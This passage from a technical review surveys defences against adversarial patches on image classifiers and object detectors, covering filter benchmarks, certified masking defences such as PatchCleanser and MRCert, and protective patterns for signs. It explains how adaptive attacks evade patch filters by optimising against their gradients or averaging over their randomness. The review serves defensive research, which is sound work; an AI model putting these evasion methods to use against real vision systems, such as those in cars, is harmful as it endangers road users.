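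| PAD | Unrelated content and different image quality | 91.4% | 76.1% | 41.0% | Largely unaffected |
| LGS | Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 86.6% | 71.6% | 29.6% | Bypassed fairly easily |
| Jedi | Irregular pixel values (high entropy) | 87.9% | 58.9% | 19.0% | Little effect |
| Zmask | Unusually strong signals inside the detector | 91.0% | 56.7% | 6.4% | Little effect |
| DIFFender | Content unlike ordinary images | 86.6% | 56.2% | 12.0% | Weakened less than NutNet |
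| NutNet | Blocks that it rebuilds badly | 89.4% | 76.5% | 55.8% | Weakened more than DIFFender |

Against ordinary attacks, NutNet had the best mean score and by far the best worst-case score, and it was among the faster filters. PAD's mean score was close to NutNet's, but it took about 30 seconds per image. It also did worse than many other filters on photographs of printed patches, because it tended to mistake people for patches. DIFFender's score may be unfairly low, because its published code was incomplete and Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild part of it.

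The ranking is less settled than the table suggests, because NutNet often lowered detection scores in Jing and colleagues' tests. For example, against the natural-looking patch described above, Faster R-CNN scored 66.4% without a defence and 64.6% with NutNet.

The benchmark also shows that a filter can locate the patch less accurately and still protect the object better. Zheng and colleagues measured how well each filter's mask overlapped the real patch, as a share of their combined area. Against patches made with a diffusion model, NAPGuard had an overlap of 35% and an AP of 74.0%, while NutNet had an overlap of only 13% but an AP of 81.3%. A mask that spills onto the background gets a poor overlap score, but it may still cover the patch and leave enough of the person visible.

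Zheng and colleagues conclude that AP for the attacked object is the better measure of a defence. Jing and colleagues argue that AP alone does not show the damage to the rest of the image. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice depends on what the system is for. A camera that only counts people still works if the defence erases a shop window from the image, but a car's vision system must also recognise the rest of the street.

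### Why natural-looking patches get through

The filters were least effective against natural-looking patches. Under one such attack, AP was 73.48% without a filter and 73.47% with SAC, whose masks hardly overlapped the patches.

Zheng and colleagues measured the frequencies in noise-like and natural-looking patches and found little difference in the high frequencies, the fine detail where neighbouring pixels change quickly. Earlier researchers had thought natural-looking patches were harder to detect because their fine detail blends into the surroundings better than a noise-like patch's does.

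They did find a difference in distribution, meaning the overall statistics of the patches' appearance. They measured it with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares sets of images using features from a neural network. Among patches made to fool Faster R-CNN, three noise-like kinds were 57 to 75 from one another, while two natural-looking kinds were 149 to 173 from those three. A filter trained on noise-like patches therefore learns little about natural-looking ones.

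One exception supports this explanation. A noise-like attack on YOLOv2 produced patches far from the other noise-like ones, and these got past filters too. NAPGuard's AP was 47.5% against them, compared with 72.9% against a more typical noise-like attack.

If the filters fail because of the distribution of patches they were trained on, training them on more varied patches should help. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adversarial YOLO and NAPGuard on 60% of their dataset and tested them on seven attacks, two of which they had left out of the training data. AP rose by 15.09 points on average. The average gain was about 10 points on the five attacks in the training data and 29 on the two new ones, where the original filters had often done very badly. About a fifth of the total gain came from SAC's AP on one of the new attacks, which rose from 4.2% to 71.3%.

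This is better evidence than the distances, because protection improved when the team changed the training data, even against attacks that were new to the filters. However, the attackers had designed all the test patches to fool detectors, without accounting for the retrained filters. Lee and colleagues' detector also resisted the patches it had trained on, but failed against new ones made to fool it.

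### Attacks aimed at the filter

A filter is an extra obstacle for the attacker, but it may also be an easier target than the recogniser. The patch must still fool the recogniser, and it must also either look harmless to the filter or make the filter cover the wrong area. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adds the filter's response to the loss he optimises. If the filter is an ordinary neural network, he can use its gradients to work out how to change each pixel to avoid detection.

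This worked against most of the filters in the benchmark. SAC, Adversarial YOLO, NAPGuard and NutNet are networks with gradients an attacker can use. LGS, the dimming defence that Chiang and colleagues had already defeated, is a fixed rule, but a smoother patch avoids the sharp changes it detects.

Zheng and colleagues give different reasons why some filters held up. They could not compute gradients through the SAM stage of PAD, so they optimized their patches to match the content and image quality of the surroundings. Although PAD was largely unaffected, the search had less information to guide it than in the attacks on other filters. A successful patch is harder to find without gradients, but an attacker could still look for one by using a similar model that provides them, or by trying changes and keeping those that work.

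DIFFender's diffusion model uses fresh random noise on each run, so a patch tuned to one run may fail on the next. But an attacker can average over this noise, just as Athalye and colleagues averaged over camera angles. This takes more computation and may need a stronger patch. The attacker also doesn't have to succeed every time, because a sign that a car misreads in half its frames is still dangerous.

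Patches tend to have irregular pixel values and cause unusually strong signals inside the detector. Jedi and Zmask rely on these properties, which seem closely connected to how patches work. When Zheng and colleagues made patches that suppressed them, the patches also became worse at fooling the detector. This is a good reason to build filters around such properties, but Jedi and Zmask scored low even against patches that weren't designed to evade them, so an attacker may not need an adaptive attack to beat them.

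If every effective patch had to have such a property, a filter that always detected it would be secure. Nobody has shown that every effective patch must have one, and natural-looking patches are a reason to doubt it. In the benchmark, looking natural did seem to make patches less effective. Two natural-looking attacks left the undefended detectors with an AP of 71% to 73%, compared with 34% to 44% for three noise-like ones. But in Wang, Ni and colleagues' tests, the same two natural-looking attacks were more effective than the same three noise-like ones, reducing undefended YOLOv3 to about 23%, compared with between 24% and 41%.

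The newer filters have had less independent scrutiny. Wang, Ni and colleagues attacked APEX with three modified losses targeting its faint detections, its mutual-information map and its edge map. They report that AP was only slightly lower under these attacks than under the ordinary attack, and that each round of optimisation took 25 to 50 seconds instead of 18. Even the slowest attack takes about seven hours for 500 rounds, which would hardly deter a determined attacker. Jing and colleagues report that an adaptive attack had almost no effect on SATED, but they give no figures.

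The benchmark's two defences with proofs of robustness protected less well against ordinary patches. With one patch on each person, they scored between 68% and 72% on two detectors, while PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet scored between 84% and 88%. However, the proofs also cover adaptive attacks that fall within their threat models.

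## Proving a prediction cannot be changed by a patch

Unlike filters, which protect the recogniser only when they find the patch, certified defences work without looking for it. They run the classifier on many partial views of an image, chosen so that a patch can appear in only some of them, and combine the answers with a fixed rule. For some images, one can then prove that no patch allowed by the threat model would change the final prediction.

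The first certified defence against patches, which Chiang and colleagues published in 2020, computed the range of values that each part of the network could take, whatever the patch contained. Its training takes a lot of computation, and it suits only small networks and images. On CIFAR10, with a 5 by 5 pixel patch, the defence classified 47.8% of unattacked images correctly and certified 30.3%. Chiang and colleagues thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet, a standard dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes.

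### A vote among narrow strips

Levine and Feizi's derandomised smoothing, from *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, classifies an image by taking a vote over narrow strips of it. They train a network to recognise objects from a vertical strip a few pixels wide, and fill the rest of the image with a value that means "no data" and differs from every real colour. To classify a picture 32 pixels wide, the program cuts out 32 overlapping strips, one starting at each column, and strips that reach the right edge continue from the left. The network classifies each strip separately, and the label with the most votes wins.

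"Derandomised" refers to an earlier method by the same researchers, which ran the network on many random selections of each image's pixels. On small images of handwritten digits, the best version used 45 of the 784 pixels at a time. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose them, so the program could only try a sample, and the guarantee held only with high probability. Each image needed between 10,000 and 100,000 runs of the network. With 32 strips, the program can try them all, so the guarantee is exact.

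Neighbouring pixels are also less likely to include part of a patch than scattered ones. In an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch, four pixels chosen at random include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time. A 2 by 2 block in a random position does so 25% of the time.

The first step of the proof is to count the strips a patch can touch. Suppose the patch is m pixels wide and fills columns i to i + m − 1. A strip of width s that starts at column x fills columns x to x + s − 1. The two overlap only if x is at least i − s + 1 and at most i + m − 1. That range contains m + s − 1 columns, so the patch touches m + s − 1 strips wherever it lies. The other strips contain the same pixels as before, so the votes on them cannot change.

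In the worst case, every touched strip had voted for the leading label A, and the attacker switches all of them to a rival B. Each switch takes one vote from A and gives one to B, which shortens the lead by two. A is therefore sure to win if

n_A − n_B > 2(m + s − 1) for every other label B

where n_A and n_B are the vote counts on the unattacked image. If the lead is exactly 2(m + s − 1), the attacker can force a tie. The program settles ties in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed list, so A is still safe if it comes before B.

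In an image with 32 columns and strips 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide touches 8 strips, so the lead must be more than 16. A vote of 26 to 6 has a lead of 20, which is large enough because the worst possible attack leaves 18 to 14. A vote of 24 to 8 could end in a tie. The leading label needs fewer votes when the other votes are split among several labels. With 20 votes for A and 3 for each of four other labels, A leads each by 17, and the worst attack leaves A ahead by 12 to 11.

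The formula doesn't include the patch's height, so the guarantee also covers a stripe 5 pixels wide running from the top of the image to the bottom, which touches the same 8 strips as a small square. But a second patch of the same width, placed elsewhere, could touch another 8 strips, and then even a vote that was unanimous without the patches could end in a tie.

With strips 4 pixels wide, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR10 images against a 5 by 5 patch and classified 83.8% of unattacked images correctly, both far above Chiang and colleagues' figures. On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi certified 13.9% against a 42 by 42 patch and classified 44.6% of unattacked images correctly. The dimming defence classified about as many images correctly under Chiang and colleagues' adaptive attack as Levine and Feizi certified, but without a guarantee. It did much better than their method on unattacked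 images, at 71%.

The accuracy is low because a narrow strip shows very little of an object. Vision transformers, which process an image as a set of tiles, cope better with such strips, and *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) reports that they made this kind of vote more accurate with less computation. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three such defences, which classify 69% to 71% of unattacked ImageNet images correctly and certify 38% to 41% against a patch 32 pixels square. That is a large improvement, but ordinary classifiers get well over 80% of unattacked images right.

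### Hiding every possible position

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) took the opposite approach and hid only a small part of the image at a time. The defence can be used with any classifier, but it works well only if the classifier can recognise an object with a piece missing.

PatchCleanser uses a grid of masks chosen so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever it lies. If neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and the patch is p pixels wide, masks of width p + s − 1 are large enough. The first mask then covers columns 0 to p + s − 2, so a patch that extends past its right edge must start at or after column s, where the second mask starts. The same argument works for every later pair of neighbours and for the vertical direction.

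A 32-by-32-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. If each mask is 64 by 64 pixels, or about 8% of the image, a grid of 36 masks can cover every possible patch position.

At least one of the 36 masked copies is then free of the patch, but the program doesn't know which. A majority vote is no help, because the attacker may control the answers on the other 35. PatchCleanser therefore uses a second round of masking:

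1. Classify all 36 masked copies. If they all get the same label, return it.
2. Otherwise, take each copy whose label differs from the majority label and add every mask in the set to it, one at a time, as a second mask. If all these doubly masked copies get the same label as the copy they came from, return that label.
3. If no copy passes this test, return the majority label.

If the first mask covers the patch, a second mask only hides a little more of an ordinary picture, so the label should stay the same. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will cover it, and the label will probably change.

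This reasoning becomes a proof when the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice, which is the same as using one mask. If an attacker adds a patch that one of the masks, A, covers, the attacked image with mask A contains no patch pixels. It is identical to the clean image with mask A, so the classifier labels it correctly.

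If the program returns a label at step 1, all the copies agree with copy A, so the label is correct.

At step 2, suppose a copy made with some other mask, B, has a wrong label. One of the second masks the program adds to this copy is A. With A and B both in place, no patch pixels are left, so the classifier gives the correct label. Because this differs from copy B's label, copy B fails the test, and the program cannot return its wrong label.

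Finally, suppose the program reached step 3 with a wrong majority label. Copy A would then have differed from the majority, so the program would have tested it at step 2. Every doubly masked version of copy A is free of the patch and gets the correct label, so copy A would have passed and the program would have stopped. The program can therefore reach step 3 only if the majority label is correct.

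In 2021, Xiang and colleagues used a vision transformer and certified 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a patch covering 2% of the image. The best earlier defence in their comparison certified 26.0%. Their defended classifier got 83.9% of unattacked images right, less than one percentage point below the same classifier with no defence. Its certified accuracy was also higher than the earlier defences' accuracy on images without a patch.

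Minority Reports, a defence from 2020, gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to achieve. It uses only one round of masking and raises an alarm if the answers disagree. In Xiang and colleagues' tests with the same masks, its certified accuracy reached 74.3%, but only about 60% at settings that matched PatchCleanser's accuracy on unattacked images. An attacker can also trigger the alarm at will, which is a problem for a car with no human driver to take over.

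PatchCleanser's guarantee holds only if the defender chooses masks large enough to cover the whole patch. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls the guarantees of PatchGuard, an older certified defence, brittle because they disappear if the patch is even slightly larger than planned. A defender using the vote among strips can check a wider patch without retraining the network, by requiring a larger lead.

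Defending against a larger patch requires larger masks, so fewer images can be certified. Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against a patch 64 pixels square, and 20.5% against one 112 pixels square, which covers a quarter of the image.

The patch's shape also matters, because a long, thin sticker can have a small area and still stick out of every square mask. To cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image, Xiang and colleagues added masks of six different shapes. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49.8% with these masks, compared with 68.2% when the threat model allowed only a 1% square. Certified accuracy was also lower against two separate 1% squares (45.8%) than against one 2% square (63.2%).

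### Training a sign classifier for the masks

PatchCleanser almost completely failed on traffic signs when Saxena and colleagues first tried it. They used 36 masks, a patch of up to 2.4% of the image, and an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The classifier got 99.2% of the German signs in GTSRB right when nothing was hidden, but they could certify only 4.8% of the signs.

In the test, a smaller network could not be certified on any of the 651 speed-limit signs because of the signs' design. Speed-limit signs differ from one another only in the digits at the centre, so a mask there can hide the difference, whereas a photograph of a dog usually still shows a dog when part of it is masked. Masks near the border caused errors on about 3% of images, while the four masks over the centre caused errors on 50% to 59%. The proof requires a correct answer for each of the 36 masks alone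 and for all 630 pairs of different masks, so one wrong answer in these 666 checks prevents certification.

Saxena and colleagues responded by training the classifier on masked signs. For each training image, the program draws two masks, i and j, from the defence's own set and adjusts the weights θ to

minimise E[ L(f_θ(x with masks i and j), y) ] over θ

where E is the average over images and pairs of masks. Mask j can come from anywhere on the grid. Half the time, mask i comes from the 16 masks nearest the centre, so the classifier gets more practice at the positions where it fails. Every training image carries masks. The proof applies to any classifier, so retraining leaves it valid and changes only how many images meet its condition.

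The table gives the results on 2,000 test images.

| Classifier and training | No patch, defence off | No patch, defence on | Certified | Patched, defence off | Patched, defence on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked signs | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |
| Small network, ordinary | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
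| Small network, masked signs | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |

For the ResNet-50, certified accuracy rose by 55 points, but accuracy on unattacked signs with the defence on fell by 2.4 points, from 96.1% to 93.7%.

These results suggest that training and proof can complement each other. With an ordinary classifier, PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy under attack, because the classifier misread so many masked signs. Training on masked signs without the defence helped the ResNet-50 a little, but lowered the small network's accuracy under attack from 76.1% to 70.0%. Both classifiers were most accurate under attack when the training and the defence were combined.

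This training is also much simpler than the adversarial training that Rao and colleagues or Li and colleagues used. It doesn't search for harmful patches, so the classifier cannot overfit to the ones a search finds. The classifier only has to learn to read a sign with pieces missing, and the double-masking rule uses that ability to protect against every patch the masks can cover.

Saxena and colleagues trained each classifier only once per setting, so how much the results would vary between runs is unknown. The size of the test set also makes the 60.0% uncertain by about two points either way. Neither could plausibly explain a gain of more than 50 points in two different networks.

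All the patches were digital. The certificates would also hold for a printed patch if it changed only pixels inside the permitted square in the camera's picture.

Saxena and colleagues still could not certify 40% of the signs. If the masks hide every mark that distinguishes two signs, a model cannot tell them apart however it is trained. This is one reason to consider changing where information appears on a sign.

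### The cost of running the classifier many times

The vote among strips runs the classifier once for every column of the image, which means 32 runs on CIFAR10 and hundreds on larger images, while an ordinary classifier runs once per image. In Xiang and colleagues' tests on one graphics processor, the vote took 4.7 seconds per ImageNet image.

PatchCleanser first runs the classifier on 36 masked copies of the image and stops if all the predictions agree. If they don't, it adds a second mask and runs the classifier again for each position of that mask, with all 666 combinations as the worst case. It is therefore slowest on images where the predictions disagree, including attacked ones. It averaged 0.67 seconds on unattacked ImageNet images, while some older certified defences with much lower accuracy took between 0.01 and 0.04 seconds.

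Using fewer masks saves time, but each one has to be larger to leave no gaps. At the fastest setting that Xiang and colleagues tried, PatchCleanser took 0.08 seconds and certified 44.3% of images instead of 62.2%. They also describe a different second round in which the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of masks. This version has the same certified accuracy but gets slightly fewer unattacked images right. Splitting an image's masked copies among several processors would also shorten the wait, and a video system could apply the defence to only some frames.

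PatchCURE, a 2024 method by some of the same researchers, moves the masking inside the network. The early layers, whose outputs each depend on only a small area of the image, run once. The program then masks their output, so only the later layers run repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues tested PatchCURE on ImageNet against a patch 32 pixels square. It classified 81.4% of unattacked images correctly and certified 53.4%. PatchCleanser's designers reported higher figures for their own method, 83.9% and 62.1%.

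*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removes the second round. It arranges the masks so that exactly k of them cover the patch wherever it lies, with k = 6 in the main tests. If the masked copies disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the program returns that label, because the k copies with the patch covered should all get the correct label. If no label appears k times, it returns the majority label. Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, 13 points above PatchCleanser.

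That figure needs a better proof. The paper's four theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover every position, and none of them shows that the voting rule returns the correct label. The rule also seems to have a gap. Suppose masks cover the patch completely in six copies and hide most of it in a seventh, and the patch fools the classifier on all the copies except these seven. The correct label then appears seven times instead of six. If no other label appears exactly six times, the program returns the majority label, which is wrong. PatchCleanser's second round handles this by testing the minority answers instead of counting them.

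CertMask's saving in time is also doubtful. Lyu and colleagues point out that the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of masks for CertMask, but with the square of the number of masks for PatchCleanser. However, CertMask needs many more masks. By the paper's formula, sixfold coverage of a patch 32 pixels wide with masks 48 pixels wide requires 1,176 masks, compared with at most 666 mask combinations for PatchCleanser.

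### Images with several objects

A single label cannot describe a street scene that contains a car, a bicycle and several people. A multi-label classifier instead gives a yes or no for each class. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each of these answers as a separate classification problem and applies PatchCleanser to it. The classes can share one set of masked copies of the image, so 80 classes need hardly more computing time than one.

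Jacob and colleagues then count how many of the classes present in an image have a "yes" they can certify. Dividing this count by the number of classes present gives certified recall, the share that the classifier will still report under any permitted attack. A similar calculation gives certified precision, the minimum share of reported classes that are actually present.

Certifying each class separately can be too pessimistic, because it allows for a different patch against each one. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a picture with a dog, a bicycle and people. None of the three classes can be certified separately, because a patch in the bottom left corner might hide the dog and the bicycle, and one near the top might hide the people. But an attacker with only one patch can remove at most two of the three correct answers, so certified recall is one third instead of zero. To calculate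 this, the program records the positions where each class is vulnerable, adds up the failures at each position and uses the highest total.

On MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 classes, the AP without patches was 91.1% for the undefended classifier and 85.3% for the defended one. Against a 2% patch, the certified AP was 41.8% when Jacob and colleagues treated the classes separately and 44.9% when they took the patch's position into account. Many objects in these scenes are small, so one mask can hide a whole object, just as it can hide the digits on a sign.

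Object detectors are harder to certify than classifiers because they return boxes as well as labels. A patch might leave the label correct but shift or shrink the box, so the defender first has to decide what counts as finding the object. ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for detectors, runs the detector on many partly masked copies of the image and merges the boxes it finds. Its guarantee covers patches that hide an object, but not patches that make the detector report something that isn't there.

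### Images that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean image and its correct label. Researchers have both for a test set, so they can estimate how often the defence is safe. A car doesn't have the correct label, and the sign in front of it may already carry a patch, so its software cannot tell whether the proof covers a particular prediction.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a natural substitute, using the classifier's own answer on the unmasked image as the reference, fails when a patch has changed that answer and the clean image would have qualified. This check issues a certificate only if every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image. The mask that covers the patch restores the original answer, which no longer matches the answer on the unmasked image, so the check fails. PatchCleanser still returns the correct label, but without a certificate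 the user can't distinguish it from a lucky guess.

Their own defence, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once. If the image keeps its unmasked label under every pair of masks, MRCert returns that label. Otherwise it looks for a single mask that gives the same label when any two more masks are added, which suggests that the first mask has removed a patch, and returns that label. If no single mask passes, it looks for a pair of masks with the same property, in case there are two patches. If no pair passes either, it returns the label of the unmasked image.

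MRCert issues a certificate only after a stricter check. If the image seemed clean, its label must stay the same under any three masks. If one mask seemed to remove a patch, the label given with that mask must stay the same when any three more are added. Zhou and colleagues prove that if an image passes, changing any one patch-sized area would not change the output. Restoring the pixels that a patch replaced is one such change, so MRCert must give the patched image the same label as it would give the clean one.

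The certified label may still be wrong, because the classifier can misclassify even a clean image. The certificate holds only if the image has at most one patch and the masks are large enough to cover it.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels square, about 0.5% of the picture. Among the attacked images that fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert returned the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%. PatchCURE did so for none, as Zhou and colleagues' theorem predicts. With patches 32 pixels square, MRCert's share was 24.8%.

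The extra masks make the clean-image guarantee harder to obtain. Against the larger patch, MRCert certified 39.5% of unattacked ImageNet images, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. Zhou and colleagues could prove in advance for only 15.6% of the images that every patched version would also receive a certificate. That proof requires the classifier to give the correct label under any four masks, the same condition PatchCleanser must meet to withstand two patches. Certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

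## Adding patterns to objects to make them easier to recognise

Training, filtering and masking all change the software. An object's owner can often change how the object looks instead, as when a drone operator repaints a landing pad. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) proposed designing these changes with the same optimisation method that attackers use. If an optimised sticker can make a network label a banana "toaster", another sticker should be able to make the network more certain that a toy plane is a plane.

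### Running the attack in reverse

An attacker who wants a patch that works under varied conditions chooses colours δ that maximise E[L(f(x′ₜ), y)], the model's average loss over random transformations t. The owner of the object keeps the same expression and changes the direction:

minimise E[L(f(x′ₜ), y)] over δ

Adversarial training also minimises a loss, but it adjusts the model's weights, whereas here the weights stay fixed and only the pattern changes.

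The owner makes one pattern for each class of object. It can be as conspicuous as he likes, because he has nothing to hide. However, he must choose it before he knows the weather or what an attacker will do, and the formula contains no attacker. A pattern d designed to withstand adversarial patches would have to solve something closer to

minimise E[ max L(f(x with pattern d and patch δ), y) ] over d, with the same inner maximum as in adversarial training

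Salman and colleagues, and three teams who developed the idea between 2021 and 2023, solve only the simpler problem, which leaves out the attacker. But Shua and colleagues, who redesign whole classes of signs, include the attacker.

To make a sticker, Salman and colleagues start with random colours. The program takes a training image of the right class, pastes the sticker on it at a random position, size and angle, and computes the gradient of the loss. It then moves every colour value a small distance η in the helpful direction:

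δ ← δ − η·sign(∇L)

This is the update from adversarial training with a minus sign in place of the plus.

A texture covers the whole surface of an object. The program renders a 3D model of the object in a random pose, puts a random picture behind it and runs the classifier on the result. The renderer cannot supply gradients, so the program records which point of the texture appears at each pixel and passes the pixel's gradient back to that point. This ignores lighting, but Athalye and colleagues used the same method to make a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle.

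Robots already use printed markers called AprilTags for a similar purpose. AprilTags need software designed to detect them, while an unadversarial pattern works with an ordinary network without retraining.

### Fog, frost and unusual angles

On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues tested the stickers under 15 kinds of image corruption, each at five severity levels. They added the sticker before applying each corruption, so the corruption degraded the sticker too. A sticker covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points, although the team had used none of these corruptions to make it.

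That gain partly reflects the design of the test. The program picks the sticker that matches the true label, so the image contains extra information about the answer, and the classifier may be recognising the sticker more than the object. Salman and colleagues therefore tried simpler ways to add the same information. QR codes read by ordinary QR software did much worse when the images were corrupted, and so did fixed patterns of random noise, even with a classifier trained to recognise them. For a landing pad, it hardly matters whether the network recognises the pad or the pattern, as long as the pattern appears only on the pad.

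In a simulated city, researchers wrapped a warplane, a minibus, a container ship and a truck in optimised textures and viewed each from 1,000 camera positions at five locations. The classifier recognised the objects more accurately with the textures than without them in clear weather, snow and fog. A simulated drone also landed faster and more reliably on a pad with an optimised surface.

For a physical test, the researchers printed stickers on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects and photographed each object from 18 positions. The classifier correctly identified the object in 27 of 72 photographs without stickers and 48 of 72 with them. Recognition improved most for a toy racing car, from 4 of 18 photographs to 15.

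Stickers optimised on flat photographs may not work well from other angles. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Physical world assistive signals for deep neural network classifiers*, compared them with stickers optimised on renderings of a 3D object from many angles and in different lighting. They tested five objects, including a traffic sign and a tram, from three angles each. The classifier recognised 7 of the 15 views without a sticker, the same 7 with the photograph-based stickers, and all 15 with the 3D-based stickers. This test was also a simulation, and it used the same kind of rendering as the team had used to optimise the 3D-based stickers.

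*Angelic Patches for Improving Third-Party Object Detector Performance* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to object detectors. Its loss adds the error in the box's position to the error in the label. The program puts the same patch at the centre of every object of a class, such as every person in a street scene, and scales it to half the shorter side of the object's box. If one person's patch partly hides another's, only the visible pixels affect the update.

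The supplementary material to *Angelic Patches* reports that patches trained without any image corruption raised Faster R-CNN's AP in synthetic fog from 36.2% to 44.1% for people and from 29.8% to 38.6% for buses. These scores average over loose and strict rules for how well a predicted box must fit the object, so they are lower than AP under a loose rule alone. Knowing the weather in advance helps because the patches can be trained for it. In synthetic frost, patches trained without frost raised AP over seven classes from 14.3% to 17.8%, while patches trained with frost raised it from 14.0% to 22.0%.

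Si and colleagues also printed patches designed for frost and filmed people, cups, bottles and laptops in four places. Under frost, which was again synthetic, the patches improved detection by about 30 points on average for each of two detectors. The gain for a single object and place ranged from zero, for a person Faster R-CNN already found every time, to 58 points for a bottle. They say that natural changes in conditions still need testing.

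### Patterns for models that someone else owns

A drone operator can optimise a landing pad's pattern for their own network, but a pattern on a pedestrian or road sign has to work for cars from many manufacturers. Si and colleagues suggest optimising the pattern on a reverse-engineered model and hoping that it also works on other models.

A pattern designed to help one model recognise an object can easily make other models less accurate. In *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2022), a pattern made for VGG-16, an older image classifier, raised that network's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR10 images from 54.7% to 98.2%. The same pattern lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on those images from 51.5% to 39.1%. The team made a pattern for each of four networks and tested it on the other three, on clean images and under three kinds of disturbance.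 In 46 of those 48 tests, the network did worse than with no pattern.

Textures made for one network had mixed results on others, although Pestana and colleagues describe the transfer of their full textures as reasonably good. They used a 3D car that three of their four networks misclassified from all three angles. A texture always worked on the network it was made for. On the other networks, full textures gave correct answers in 17 of 36 cases, compared with 6 of 36 for the plain car. Strong textures that left the windows, lights and tyres uncovered gave only 3 of 36. InceptionV3 recognised the plain car from two of the three angles, but from none when the car had a strong texture made for another network.

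Si and colleagues also found that their patches transferred poorly between Faster R-CNN and SSD, a single-stage detector. They then made one patch for both, alternating between the two detectors' gradients at each update. This patch also improved detection by FCOS, RetinaNet and YOLOv5, which they had not used to make it. It's the best evidence so far that one pattern can work on models its maker has never seen, though the detectors all do the same task and the work covered only a few classes of object.

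Wang, Yin and colleagues combine four classifiers in a more elaborate way. Their pattern is a frame around the object, so it doesn't cover anything a driver needs to read. The program makes the frame in three stages:

1. It optimises the frame by itself, with no photograph inside, until another classifier assigns it to the right class with high probability. The loss is −log P(δ), where P(δ) is that probability.
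2. It puts the frame around clean photographs of the class and makes a separate version for each of the four classifiers, raising the probability of the right label.
3. It merges the four versions into one by minimising

(1/N) Σ ‖G(x with δ) − G(x with δᵢ)‖²

Here N is 4, δ is the shared frame and δᵢ is the version for classifier i. G is a Gram matrix, a table showing how closely the colours match at each pair of positions in the image. The shared frame therefore copies how the colours in the four versions relate across the whole image, without having to copy each pixel. The program then repeats the second and third stages, starting from the shared frame.

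The idea is that different networks rely on similar large-scale relations in an image. This is plausible, and removing either the first or the third stage lowered accuracy. However, the main results for the shared frame appear to come from the same four networks used to make it. They show that one frame can work for several known models, but not that it would work for an unknown one.

### From bad weather to attackers

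A pattern that helps a network recognise an object through fog might also make the object harder to attack. The pattern raises the correct label's score, so an attacker has to lower it further.

Salman and colleagues and Si and colleagues did not test their patterns against an attacker. Pestana and colleagues did, but only against faint noise added to the whole image. They altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs to make them easier to classify, then used PGD to add the noise. Under the weakest version of this attack, VGG-16 classified 59.2% of the altered photographs correctly, compared with 1.4% of the originals. This is a large effect, but they had digitally adjusted each photograph for its true label, which nobody can do for a street scene. Wu and colleagues also found that resistance to noise often fails to carry over to patches.

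Wang, Yin and colleagues tested patterns directly against adversarial patches. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR10 for two of their four networks, with patterns made for all four together. The unadversarial patterns come from the team's own version of Salman and colleagues' method.

| Pattern | VGG-16, corrupted | VGG-16, adversarial patch | ResNet-50, corrupted | ResNet-50, adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
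| None | 54.7% | 20.0% | 51.5% | 53.5% |
| Unadversarial | 70.4% | 29.2% | 62.6% | 49.4% |
| Defensive frame | 91.0% | 40.8% | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The defensive frame helped both networks in both tests, which supports the inference that a pattern that helps in bad weather will also help against attackers. The unadversarial pattern is a counterexample, since it raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 11 points on corrupted images but lowered it by 4 points under adversarial patches. Even where both scores rose, the gain on corrupted images did not reliably predict the gain against patches. With the defensive frame, VGG-16 classified nine in ten corrupted images correctly but still misclassified most of the attacked ones.

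The team then printed frames for three real traffic signs: a 20 speed limit, "no entry" and "straight ahead or left". They photographed each sign from three distances and three angles, with no pattern, an unadversarial one or a defensive frame, and under four conditions. This made 324 photographs, or 27 for each combination of pattern and condition. A ResNet trained on German signs classified them, with these numbers correct out of 27:

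| Condition | No pattern | Unadversarial | Defensive frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 16 | 14 | 19 |
| Snow | 14 | 12 | 20 |
| Brightness | 13 | 12 | 19 |
| Adversarial patch | 8 | 8 | 17 |

The frame doubled the number of attacked signs that the classifier read correctly. Wang, Yin and colleagues report an average improvement of 26.86 points over the unadversarial pattern, which did slightly worse than no pattern. The gain over plain signs is about 22 points.

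This result is encouraging, but the test was small. A classifier tends to get photographs of the same sign all right or all wrong, so 27 photographs of three signs are weaker evidence than photographs of 27 different signs. The camera was always within a metre of the sign. Even at that distance, the classifier performed poorly without an attack, misreading 11 of the 27 photographs of plain signs.

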